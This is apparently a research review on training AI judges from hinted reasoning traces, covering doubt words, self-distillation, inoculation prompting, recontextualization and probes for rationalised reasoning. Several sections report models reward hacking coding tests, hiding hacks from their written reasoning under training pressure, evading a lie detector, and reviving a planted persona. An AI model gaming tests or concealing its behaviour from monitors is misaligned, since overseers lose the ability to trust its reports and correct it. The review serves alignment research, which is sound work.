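| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The last column, calculated from the two before it, adjusts for the difference in trace length. When the model was given the full solution, its traces had about two thirds fewer doubt words per token, so shorter traces explain only part of the drop.

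The second row is the most relevant to verdict hints. The write-up included the final answer, yet the model expressed doubt almost as often as it did with no help. Most of the doubt disappeared only when the model had detailed reasoning to follow. A verdict hint reveals even less than a write-up, so its information alone may remove little doubt. But with a verdict hint, the model must also argue for the verdict, whereas here it only had to solve the problem correctly. In the answer-conditioning experiment, the request to justify a visible answer caused most of the damage.

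### What a model loses by imitating these traces

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on either 800 natural traces or 800 induced traces, which were written with the full solution in view. Every trace in both sets reached the correct answer.

| Training | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| SFT on natural traces | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
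| SFT on induced traces | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

Training on the induced traces cut the AIME24 score by more than half, while training on the natural traces changed it little. Checking final answers would not have prevented the drop, because none of them were wrong.

A similar loss appeared in self-distillation, a method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that can see the solution. The model writes an attempt without seeing the solution, and training then moves each of its next-token predictions towards the copy's. The predictions differed most at words expressing hesitation. For the most common sentence-opening forms of "Hmm", the difference was 4 to 7 times the average for all frequent tokens, and it was also well above average for every other doubt word measured. Training therefore pushed especially hard against these words. The model lost about 40% of its original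 score on AIME24, while ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the score from 54.7% to 56.0%.

One AIME24 problem asks for the number of ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that, read as numbers, the rows add up to 999 and the columns add up to 99. The self-distilled model worked out that the digits in each column add up to 9 and that those in the top row add up to 8. It then left out the top-row condition and answered 1,000. It checked its work only against the example grid in the problem, which meets that condition and so could not reveal the error. The model trained with GRPO kept rechecking its work and reached the correct answer, 45.

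Expressing doubt seems to help because each new token depends on the text before it. After writing "Wait, is that correct?", a model is likely to check its work. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this on failed solutions by two Qwen3 base models. They cut each solution off after 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of its length, inserted a short expression of doubt, and let the model continue. About 15% of the failed solutions then reached the correct answer. Without the inserted doubt, the models recovered less often, and almost never when 90% of the solution was written. The inserted words did not identify the error, so the models had to find it themselves.

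Kim and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that even occasional doubt is enough. Let $H_0$ be the model's initial uncertainty about the answer, measured as entropy. Suppose that while its uncertainty is above a level $\eta$, the model writes a doubt word with probability at least $\rho$ at each step, and that each such word lowers the uncertainty by at least $\delta$. The expected number of steps until the uncertainty reaches $\eta$ is then at most

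$$\frac{H_0 - \eta}{\rho\,\delta}.$$

For example, with $H_0 = 3$ bits, $\eta = 1$, $\rho = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the limit is 2,000 tokens. Halving the rate of doubt words doubles the limit. But this result depends mostly on the assumption that every doubt word reduces uncertainty. A model can also become certain of a wrong answer, so lower uncertainty does not guarantee a correct one.

### Doubt or length

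In the SFT experiment, the natural traces averaged about 12,000 tokens and the induced ones about 2,000, so the model trained on induced traces may just have learned to stop too early. Kim and colleagues did not train a model on natural traces as short as the induced ones, but several of their other results are relevant to this explanation.

In one test, they limited responses to 4,096 tokens during both GRPO and self-distillation. The two methods eventually reached similar training scores, but GRPO still did better on AIME24 and AMC23. This makes length a less likely explanation for the gap, though responses could still differ in length under the same limit.

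Kim and colleagues also compared changes in word frequency. After self-distillation, the average doubt word appeared about 12 fewer times per response, while the average across the whole vocabulary changed by less than one. They conclude that training specifically reduced doubt. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because most words in a vocabulary are rare and a word that appears once cannot lose 12 uses, so cutting every word by the same proportion would also produce a large gap.

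A more direct test penalised doubt words during GRPO, with no solution in view. GRPO gives each token a number called an advantage, which is positive if training should make the token more likely and negative if it should make it less likely. At every doubt word, the researchers replaced the advantage $A_t$ with

$$\tilde A_t = \min(A_t, -0.5).$$

Each doubt word therefore became less likely even when it appeared in a correct solution. The model wrote shorter responses and scored lower than under ordinary GRPO, though the damage was milder than with self-distillation. Kim and colleagues suggest that the list of ten words missed other ways of expressing doubt.

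This is good evidence that the penalty caused harm, but expressed doubt and trace length both fell, so their effects can't be separated. The list also includes "check", so the penalty may have directly discouraged checking. A useful control would penalise ten equally common words that have nothing to do with doubt. In the answer-conditioning experiment, shortening the natural traces to match the length of the induced ones barely affected accuracy, so length alone is an unlikely explanation, although the difference in length was smaller in that experiment.

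Kim and colleagues asked the model to include as much uncertainty as possible while it could see the solution, but self-distillation with this prompt still caused a large loss of accuracy. The traces contained 31.4 doubt words in 3,098 tokens, or about 10 per 1,000, not far below the natural rate of 14. They were still much shorter than natural traces, which may be part of the reason for the loss. A model that can see the solution may also write "perhaps" without having anything to check.

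### Why chemistry gained where maths lost

Earlier work on the same self-distillation method found the opposite in chemistry, where answers became shorter and more accurate than with GRPO. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the problems were. The chemistry dataset had 2,400 questions of only six main types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test questions came from the same collection. A coding dataset where the method also did well used the same 131 problems for training and testing. The maths training set had about 14,000 different problems, and the test problems came from separate competitions.

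They tested this explanation within maths by training Qwen3-8B on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 problems with its long reasoning mode turned off. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, it fell behind GRPO. On unfamiliar problems from AIME24 and MATH-500, it did the most harm when the training set was smallest.

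So a model can do very well on familiar problems while losing the ability to handle new ones. Because the experiment stayed within maths, differences between subjects cannot explain its results. It does not prove that variety explains the gain in chemistry. Showing that would require testing the chemistry model on new types of question. A judge could suffer a similar loss, and test comparisons from the same collection as its training data would not reveal it.

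### An order to show no doubt

A verdict hint both gives the model information and sets the tone of its reasoning. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of tone alone by adding one sentence to the prompt, "Proceed directly without expressing uncertainty or doubt within the reasoning steps", without showing the model a solution. For each of five models, they collected correct traces on 800 problems and used SFT to train the model on its own traces.

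All five models scored lower on AIME24 afterwards. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, and the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 50.0% to 30.0%. The other three, all Qwen models without the same training in long reasoning, fell from between 13.3% and 16.7% to between 3.3% and 10.0%.

These figures probably overstate the harm. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the smaller drops are two to four problems. The largest drop also depends on how the researchers generated the answers. The original 32-billion-parameter model scored 80.0% under the best of three settings, but only 50.0% under greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. In a related experiment, Kim and colleagues used the better result for the original models but always tested the fine-tuned models with greedy decoding. They do not say which setting they used for the fine-tuned models here, but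 if it was also greedy decoding, the fair comparison is 50.0% with 43.3%, a difference of two problems.

The traces may also differ from natural reasoning in more than tone. Kim and colleagues write that the absence of doubt is the only difference, but they do not report trace lengths. A model that follows the instruction might skip checks as well as the words that introduce them. The problems it can solve this way may also be easier than average. Kim and colleagues did not train a comparison model on 800 of its own ordinary traces, although in the other study such training lowered the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's AIME24 score by only about four points.

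The experiment therefore supports the idea that an instruction about tone can harm a model through SFT, but it gives a poor estimate of the size of that harm. A verdict hint is also less direct than an instruction about tone, because it tells the model what to argue without telling it to sound certain.

### Doubt words are not calibration

Models sometimes express doubt when their reasoning is correct. Kim and colleagues collected cases in which four reasoning models expressed doubt without any visible sign of an error, and had GPT-5 assess whether the reasoning up to that point was wrong. GPT-5 judged it wrong in only 24% of cases on average, ranging from 16% for Qwen3-14B to 37% for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Expressing doubt this often can still be worthwhile if checking takes little compute and the justified doubts lead the model to catch errors it would otherwise miss.

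Training can remove some of this hesitation without much loss of accuracy. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B using GRPO, with its long reasoning mode on, it wrote fewer doubt words and shorter responses, and its scores on new problems stayed about the same. Self-distillation removed more doubt but lowered the scores. With the long reasoning mode off, even self-distillation raised the AMC23 score from 67% to 73% while halving response length, though the score on the harder AIME24 fell from 25% to 23%.

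Counting particular words is also an imperfect measure of doubt, because models can express doubt in other words. When Kim and colleagues blocked two DeepSeek models from using nine doubt words, performance fell by around 10%. The models sometimes wrote "hold on" instead of "wait", or "it's possible that" instead of "maybe".

Even a perfect count of doubts would not measure calibration, because a doubt in the middle of a trace usually concerns a single step, not the final answer. One model could question five steps, confirm them all and state a confidence of 0.95, while another wrote no doubt words and stated 0.6. Both would be well calibrated if their answers were right 95% and 60% of the time, respectively. If a model wrote "wait" forty times in every trace, those doubts would not help a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

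There is some evidence that models express more doubt when questions are harder for them. On AIME24, the smallest DeepSeek model that Kim and colleagues examined, with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote "wait" 75% more often than the 14-billion-parameter model. Doubt words were also more common on harder tests. But these results do not show whether wrong answers contain more doubt than right answers to equally hard questions. One way to find out would be to calculate the AUROC, treating a low count of doubt words as high confidence, but neither study did this.

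Self-distillation also made the DeepSeek model more certain about its next token, reducing average entropy from 0.378 to 0.248. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a real drop in internal uncertainty. Since accuracy fell too, the model may well have become overconfident. However, certainty about the next token is different from certainty about the answer, and in an example from the other study, Kim and colleagues found that entropy fell at similar rates in correct and incorrect solutions. Detecting overconfidence would require comparing the model's confidence in its final answers with whether they were correct, as the calibration experiments did.

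### What this means for verdict pairs

If both traces in a verdict pair lack doubt, that shared trait largely cancels out in DPO. But if defending a false verdict makes the model hedge more, DPO would teach it to avoid words such as "perhaps". Pairs that combine a natural trace with an induced one, as in Think-J, could make the model express more or less doubt, depending on which trace is usually chosen.

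How much expressed doubt a judge can lose in training also depends on the starting model. Con-J began as Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model that probably expressed little doubt. Kim and colleagues found that six Qwen models without special training in long reasoning noticed and corrected a mistake in fewer than 1% of their solutions. A model that reasons at length expresses more doubt to begin with, so a judge built from one could lose more.

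### Saying less without doing less

Training on the wording of reasoning can also hide a behaviour without stopping it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) in a small training run, separate from any production model, in which training acted directly on the model's written reasoning.

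During training, words related to hacking became 61% rarer, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run with the written reasoning hidden, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before, which suggests that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

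This was reinforcement learning, without induced traces or preference pairs, and it concerned reward hacking instead of doubt. The penalty on doubt words, by contrast, lowered accuracy as well as changing the wording. A likely reason is that a model can take a shortcut without naming it, whereas writing "wait" is often how it begins to recheck a step. A judge that stops expressing doubt may therefore have stopped checking its work, in which case its accuracy would probably fall. It may instead still detect problems but no longer mention them, and then its accuracy could stay the same while its reasons became less informative.

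## How a removed instruction can persist in the trained model

Developers usually delete a verdict hint before training but keep the text that the model wrote under it. The deleted hint can still affect the trained model. Suppose a model writes texts $y$ for an input $x$ with an extra instruction $h$ in the prompt, and SFT then pairs those texts with $x$ alone. SFT moves a model towards the distribution of its training texts, so a perfect learner would end with

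$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_0(y \mid x, h),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training. It would do by default what it previously did only when instructed. Developers sometimes want this. In context distillation, they write a prompt that makes a model perform better, train the model on the results without the prompt, and so make the improvement permanent.

If the effect is unwanted, filtering texts by their final answers doesn't solve the problem, because a model following $h$ wrote the reasoning in the texts that pass.

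### Cheating learned from honest solutions

In August 2025, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner tested whether the effect of a bad instruction could persist after such filtering. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program can pass the wrong test only by treating its input as a special case, which they counted as reward hacking. In the system prompt, they told the model to pass the tests even if this meant writing special cases, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. A judge model classified 28% of the solutions written under this prompt as hacks.

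The researchers then built a training set without any hacks. They sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones, filtered out any remaining hacks and checked the results by hand, which left only 146 examples. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions, either keeping the test-passing prompt in the input or removing it, and tested it on new problems of the same kind.

Although the model trained only on honest solutions, it hacked significantly more after training than before when the prompt was removed. When the prompt was kept, it hacked less after training, as one would expect. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) cites this experiment as a case where removing an explanation from the prompt increased reward hacking.

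The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. Without the prompt, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often before this training. In every model, removing the prompt still led to more hacking than keeping it. Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from text with no visible connection to them, usually requires both models to share the same base model, so it is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

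A more ordinary explanation is that the honest solutions came with reasoning about the tests. One task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model's reasoning identified the error and discussed adding a condition to get around it, but the final program was correct. Because the program was honest, the example stayed in the training set. A judge model classified 50% of the traces as mentioning the test cases, 32% as stating an intention to pass them, and 20% as pointing out that one was wrong.

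An invented example shows how training on honest solutions can increase hacking in one model and reduce it in another. Suppose a model thinks about passing tests in 10% of its traces. It hacks in 40% of those traces and 5% of the others, for an overall rate of 8.5%. Training on honest solutions halves both hacking rates, to 20% and 2.5%, but raises the share of traces about tests to 50%, so the overall rate rises to 11.25%. If a model already thought about tests in half its traces, its hacking rate would instead fall from 22.5% to 11.25%, much as the GPT-4.1 models improved.

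### Objections to the experiment

Readers questioned whether the training set was free of hacks, since a judge model had done much of the filtering. The researchers replied that the set was small enough to check many examples by hand, and that they had removed two or three hacks the judge had missed. They had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed.

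Another reader suspected that the filter had mostly kept problems that were hard to cheat on. On such problems, a model may only be able to talk about cheating, so training on them could still encourage cheating. The researchers answered that sampling ten solutions per problem often produced an honest one even where the model usually cheated. This reduces the selection effect but doesn't remove it.

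A third reader wanted to see more traces because the published examples all looked suspicious. The researchers took a random sample of ten and judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. The effect therefore came from a dataset in which most of the reasoning looked normal.

The researchers also reported that training on honest solutions with the prompt removed caused nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. One reader called this comparison misleading because the ordinary training had kept the test-passing prompt. I think the reader is right. The inoculation experiments below show that keeping such a prompt can suppress the behaviour it asks for, so the comparison makes the effect of removing it look larger than it is.

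The experiment also does not show whether the reasoning caused the effect. Several readers suggested training on the programs without the reasoning, and the researchers agreed that this would be a valuable test. They did not think their result explained why leading commercial models hack, but they warned that any training that makes a model reason more about hacking might make it hack more.

### Recontextualization

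The same effect can make a model behave better if developers reverse the two prompts, a method Azarbal and several colleagues call recontextualization. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model first writes responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. The model therefore learns to behave well even when the prompt allows it to misbehave.

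In one experiment, Azarbal's group had GPT-4.1-mini answer requests paired with a crude scoring rule, such as counting keywords. They sampled 50 answers to each request and trained the model with SFT on the highest-scoring ones. Ordinary training taught the model to exploit such rules, while recontextualization prevented this and even reduced the exploitation. A general instruction about overfitting to the scoring rule worked better than one describing the exact trick, so developers may not need to predict every form of misbehaviour.

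A second experiment used reinforcement learning with a lie detector that caught 70% of lies, so the reward favoured undetected lies. Recontextualization reduced deception and raised the reward for honest answers, but the researchers later found that part of this benefit was a side effect of their training setup. GRPO ignores some updates when a text's probability changes too much, and they had compared probabilities under two different prompts, so many texts dropped out of training. Random prompts gave comparable results in that setup, so the experiment is weak evidence that the contrast between the prompts mattered, though the SFT experiment doesn't have this flaw.

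With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training did slightly better than recontextualization. Recontextualization can also make a model worse at following instructions. In the lie-detector experiment, one version of the method placed an instruction to lie before all of the model's texts, though only about 25% of them were deceptive at the start. A model can learn from such data that it need not follow the prompt. In a separate experiment on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the method lowered scores on a test of following precise instructions by about 2%.

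### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting trains a model with an instruction that explains an unwanted behaviour, adding one if the input has none, and removes it only when the model is in use. Tan and colleagues tested it with GPT-4.1 on maths solutions rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary SFT taught the model to write in both Spanish and capitals. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English after that instruction was removed.

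Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. The SFT formula supports this. The update to each training token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The update is then proportional to 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, which is about twenty times smaller.

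The meaning of the instruction also matters. In one test, Tan and colleagues taught a small Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar association between Alice and capital letters worked less well.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) developed the same method independently and adopted Tan's suggested name for it. They trained Qwen2-7B on programs that all hacked their tests. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training, probably because it learned the format and syntax without the hacking. Instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually left less of it after training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested.

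A contributor to the project later proposed a different mechanism in a discussion of *Inoculation prompting*. On this view, the instruction makes the model behave even worse than the training texts, so training on them doesn't strengthen its tendency to hack. This explanation also predicts that a stronger instruction should protect better, so the correlations are consistent with both mechanisms.

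Part of the effect may not depend on the instruction's meaning. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that irrelevant training prompts also sometimes suppressed learned traits. A model can tie whatever it learns to any sentence that appears in every training example, even a fact about Venus. Fixed inoculation prompts often suppressed wanted traits along with unwanted ones. Using thousands of rewordings instead restored many of the wanted traits but usually brought back some of the unwanted ones. Riché and Warncke used only one training run for each result, and in one of their setups irrelevant prompts strengthened the traits.

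### What remains behind the prompt

Inoculation mostly restricts a behaviour to certain prompts rather than erasing it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models trained with an inoculation instruction exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time when the instruction was present and almost never when it was absent. Results vary in reinforcement learning, where *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes the protection against reward hacking as only partial.

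Other prompts can also bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". A model trained without this prompt called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in the format used for those answers. Most of the inoculated models did so in at most 1% of responses, but restoring the training prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. Prompts with the opposite meaning, such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in many cases.

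With a different inoculation prompt, the persona stayed hidden unless the test prompt closely resembled that prompt, so the danger depends on the wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that revived a behaviour most strongly also brought the model's internal state closer to its state during inoculated training. This correlation does not show that the similarity causes the behaviour to return.

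The problem was smaller when a model trained on its own texts or when the training texts included reasoning, and both conditions often apply to induced traces. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction to do so, then asked them unrelated questions with that instruction still present. GPT-4.1 gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's texts, but 11.6% after training on its own. In a similar test on DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning in the training texts lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. The reasoning may help because it explains why the model is giving a wrong answer.

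Dubiński and colleagues also discuss results from Anthropic, where inoculation reduced broad misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models wrote their own texts and reasoned throughout, which may partly explain the stronger result. The tests did not include the inoculation prompt, so they don't show how the models would behave if a similar prompt appeared in use.

### Evidence close to verdict hints

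In the experiment most like keeping a verdict hint, Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on school maths. Each user proposed a correct solution to a problem about common divisors. The training responses praised the user and confirmed the answer, so the model also learned to confirm wrong answers. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this sycophancy. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

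This was SFT with true hints only. The result is also weak evidence about whether the model could recognise errors, since a model can stop agreeing with wrong answers without learning to correct them. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* examined this on a rebuilt version of the task. When the instruction came after the user's message, agreement with false answers fell by 20.9 percentage points on average, but fewer than 0.6% of responses corrected the user in any condition tested. The models instead refused, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's reasoning. A judge that became less willing to accept answers in this way would not be any better at judging them.

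The closest evidence on DPO is in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026). They planted traits, including overconfidence, in 5% of the prompts used to train Llama-3.1-8B. In the planted DPO pairs, the chosen text showed the trait and the rejected text did not. Inoculation prompts substantially reduced the traits in the trained model, but the traits were also present in the earlier SFT data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect on DPO. In a later experiment on refusing harmful requests, inoculation gave no consistent improvement, and they left it out of their results.

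It is also less clear why inoculation should work with DPO. If the reference model is given the same instruction as the model in training, the DPO loss starts at 0.693 with or without the instruction, whereas in SFT the instruction lowers the starting loss. The model can still learn to associate the trait with the instruction during DPO.

### Dropping the hint

None of these experiments compares DPO runs that differ only in whether the verdict hint is kept, so we can only infer how dropping it affects training on verdict pairs. In SFT on traces written under true hints, dropping the hint should teach the model to argue as though it had already been told the verdict. The experiments on visible answers fit this, since students trained on traces written to reach a known answer also stated their own answers early.

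DPO on opposite hints works differently because each pair contains the effects of both. For texts written under a true hint $h^+$ and a false hint $h^-$, the first update changes the log-probability of a text in proportion to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x, h^+) - \pi_0(y \mid x, h^-).$$

Training pushes the model towards behaviour that the true hint caused and away from behaviour that the false hint caused. RLCD used the same kind of contrast, with descriptions of good and bad replies instead of hints. Habits that are equally common under both hints largely cancel out, like other shared artefacts.

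A small imbalance can have a large effect. Suppose a habit, such as opening with the verdict, appears in 80% of chosen traces and 60% of rejected ones, independently within each pair. Only the chosen trace has it in 32% of pairs, and only the rejected trace has it in 12%. If the traces are otherwise alike, the ideal-learner formula implies that training multiplies the odds of the habit by $(32/12)^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ this is about 18,000, which would take a habit from 30% of natural traces to nearly all of them. Real training would stop well short of this, but its objective doesn't hold the rate at 80%, as SFT on the chosen traces would.

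The contrast should be most useful on comparisons that the model gets wrong by itself, where the false-hint trace may resemble its real mistake.

### Keeping the hint

DPO needs the same input for both texts in a pair, so a developer can't simply leave each trace with the hint that produced it. The options lead to different lessons, all of them inferred:

| Training | Hint in the training input | What the model may learn |
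|---|---|---|
| SFT on true-hint traces | None | To argue as if it already had the verdict |
| SFT on true-hint traces | True hint | To justify a stated verdict, with less change when no verdict is stated |
| DPO on opposite-hint pairs | None | To favour true verdicts, along with habits more common under true hints |
| DPO on opposite-hint pairs | Always the true hint | To agree with a stated verdict |
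| DPO on opposite-hint pairs | Always the false hint | To contradict a stated verdict |
| DPO on opposite-hint pairs | Each hint equally often | To judge without relying on a stated verdict |

Always keeping the true hint would let the model order every pair correctly by copying the hint, without learning to judge the answers. In use, a judge gets no such hint, but it may well see a user's opinion about which answer is better, and a judge trained to agree with stated verdicts might adopt that opinion. Always keeping the false hint has a similar problem, because the model could order every pair correctly by contradicting the hint, and might then learn to reject users' opinions.

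Using every pair twice, once with each hint, removes both shortcuts. As with balanced verdicts, the model then has to use the question and the answers to lower its loss. Half of this training resembles recontextualization, because the model learns to favour the true verdict while the prompt gives the false one. That half might make judges more resistant to users' mistaken opinions. However, Riché and Warncke's results suggest a risk that the model could learn to judge better only when a hint is present. Varying the wording and including some pairs without any hint would reduce that risk.

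Ye and colleagues didn't report results for a version of Con-J that kept the hints, so we can't tell from the accuracy they measured whether dropping the hints was the best choice.

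## How to tell what a trained model has learned

Language models also rationalise when no prompt tells them what to conclude. A model asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X may say "yes" both times and justify both answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested 15 models for this behaviour. If induced traces resemble this spontaneous rationalisation, training a judge to reject false-hint traces might also make it better at rejecting its own bad arguments. If they don't, the judge may only learn to recognise arguments prompted by a false hint.

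### Instructed and spontaneous rationalisation

In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) made two kinds of rationalised trace, both ending in the correct answer to a maths problem. For instructed traces, they told a model the correct answer and asked for convincing reasoning that leads to it. For hint-influenced traces, they took problems that a model had got wrong and asked again, adding "I think the answer is [correct answer], but I'm not sure". They kept a trace if the model switched to that answer without mentioning the suggestion. This gave 185 traces from Llama-3.1-8B and 70 from Qwen2.5-7B.

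They then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal state as input, to separate each kind from traces in which the model had solved a problem unaided. The probes never had access to the instruction or the hint. On unseen traces, the AUROC for instructed traces ranged from 0.56 to 0.81 across seven models, and the AUROC for hint-influenced traces was 0.75 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen.

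The next test used traces from ordinary prompts. Human annotators had marked whether the written reasoning was the real basis for each answer. The table gives the AUROC of the same probes on these traces, averaged over all layers.

| Probe trained on | Tested on human-labelled traces with | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed traces | Wrong answers | 0.431 | – |
| Instructed traces | Right answers | 0.557 | 0.517 |
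| Hint-influenced traces | Wrong answers | 0.616 | 0.484 |
| Hint-influenced traces | Right answers | 0.555 | 0.425 |

Only the 0.616 result was clearly better than chance. Llama's probes also transferred modestly between the two constructed sets, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.63. Instructed and hint-influenced traces therefore have something in common, but whatever distinguishes instructed traces did not help detect spontaneous rationalisation.

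Even the successful transfer depended on the model and the source of the problems. When the hint-influenced traces came from logic puzzles instead of maths, Llama's probe failed (0.429) and Qwen's did slightly better than chance (0.553). Some of the training labels were doubtful, because Llama solved 59% of its hint-influenced problems when it retried them once without a hint. On the 47 problems it failed repeatedly, the transfer was about as strong (0.596), but there were too few traces to rule out chance.

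This matters for verdict pairs because Con-J's true-hint prompt closely resembles the instructed one. A detector trained on true-hint traces may therefore miss a judge's spontaneous rationalisations. The experiment included no false hints, and the human-labelled set had only 221 unfaithful traces from the two models, so the resemblance may be stronger than these probes could show.

Angdembay and colleagues also found that a common test of reasoning was misleading. The test deletes one step at a time and measures how much the probability of the final answer changes, on the theory that deleting a real reason should change it more. On the human-labelled traces, its AUROC was 0.35, so it was wrong more often than right. A likely reason is that deleting a step matters less when the model can really solve the problem, and so can recover, than when its answer rests on a contrived argument. GPT-4o-mini,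 which judged the traces by reading them, did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on right answers and 0.68 on wrong ones.

### Following a hint and agreeing with it

A model that gives the hinted answer may have given it without the hint. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) therefore asked three models each multiple-choice question with and without a hint. They call an answer "motivated" if it changed to match the hint and "aligned" if it already matched without the hint.

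The same distinction applies to verdict pairs. Suppose a judge model is right on 80% of comparisons without a hint. On those comparisons, the true hint agrees with the judge's own verdict and the false hint contradicts it. If the judge only learned to prefer the trace that matches the verdict it would have given anyway, it would still order 80% of the pairs correctly. Training would lower the loss without adding knowledge, so any test needs the untrained model as a baseline.

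Mirtaheri and Belkin could often predict a motivated answer from the model's internal state before it had written a word, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82. Probes applied at the end of the trace outperformed GPT-5-nano, which read the whole trace. But a probe could often recover the hint even when the model's answer did not follow it, so finding a hint in the internal state does not prove that the model used it.

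A more direct approach, described in *Telling FIBS* (2026), is to ask a model that had an answer key whether it would have given the same answer without one, and to probe its reply. In most of the larger models, one probe flagged 53% to 97% of the lies and at most 7% of the honest replies.

Probes can depend heavily on the prompts used to build them. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built probes to detect whether a model can tell it is being tested. Probes built from different wordings had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, where 1 means the same direction. Probes built from the same wording but different questions were almost identical. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe trained on short reconstructed contexts performed near chance on full conversations. A probe for verdict hints would need to be built from several wordings of the hint and tested on the judge's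 ordinary traces.

### Verdicts formed before the reasons

A judge might settle on its verdict before it writes any reasons. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such early answers in five small chat models, using yes-or-no questions such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They recorded each model's internal state just before the reasoning began and computed

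$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}},$$

where $\mu_{\text{yes}}$ and $\mu_{\text{no}}$ are the average states for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". They then predicted the answers to new questions from how closely the state pointed in the direction of $w$. The AUROC was about 0.99 or higher for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 for sport, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logic puzzles. Logic puzzles were also where reasoning improved accuracy most, so the models were probably still working out those answers as they wrote.

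Adding multiples of $w$ to a model's internal state during generation flipped many correct answers, and more often than adding a random direction of the same size did. The models sometimes invented facts to fit the new answer. One wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Another wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

The intervention continued while the model wrote its final answer, so part of the effect may have come from changing the answer directly. The results were also much weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. Its answers were harder to predict on three of the four tasks, and steering flipped barely more answers than random directions did.

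A judge model can reach its verdict before it writes its reasons and still base that verdict on knowledge. For example, it may recognise immediately that an iPhone does not belong at the battle of Iwo Jima. The method can therefore show whether the reasons come too late to produce the verdict, but not whether the verdict is based on knowledge. Con-J was equally accurate with and without reasons, which would fit a judge that decides early.

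### Inserting a false argument

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested whether reasons affect answers by changing the reasons. For 7,186 problems, they had OpenAI's o3 write an argument with a subtle flaw that leads to a wrong answer. They placed it at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They counted only cases where the model, left alone, argued for a different answer. To pass, a model had to meet two conditions:

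- Its reasoning and answer had to support the same conclusion throughout, both with and without the insertion, unless it openly explained a change of mind.
- The insertion had to change the conclusion of either its later reasoning or its answer.

Twelve open reasoning models passed about half the time on average, ranging from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B. The pass rate was lowest for code (24%) and maths (28%) and highest for legal decisions (70%). In most failures, the model was inconsistent after the insertion, such as by returning to the original answer without pointing out the flaw.

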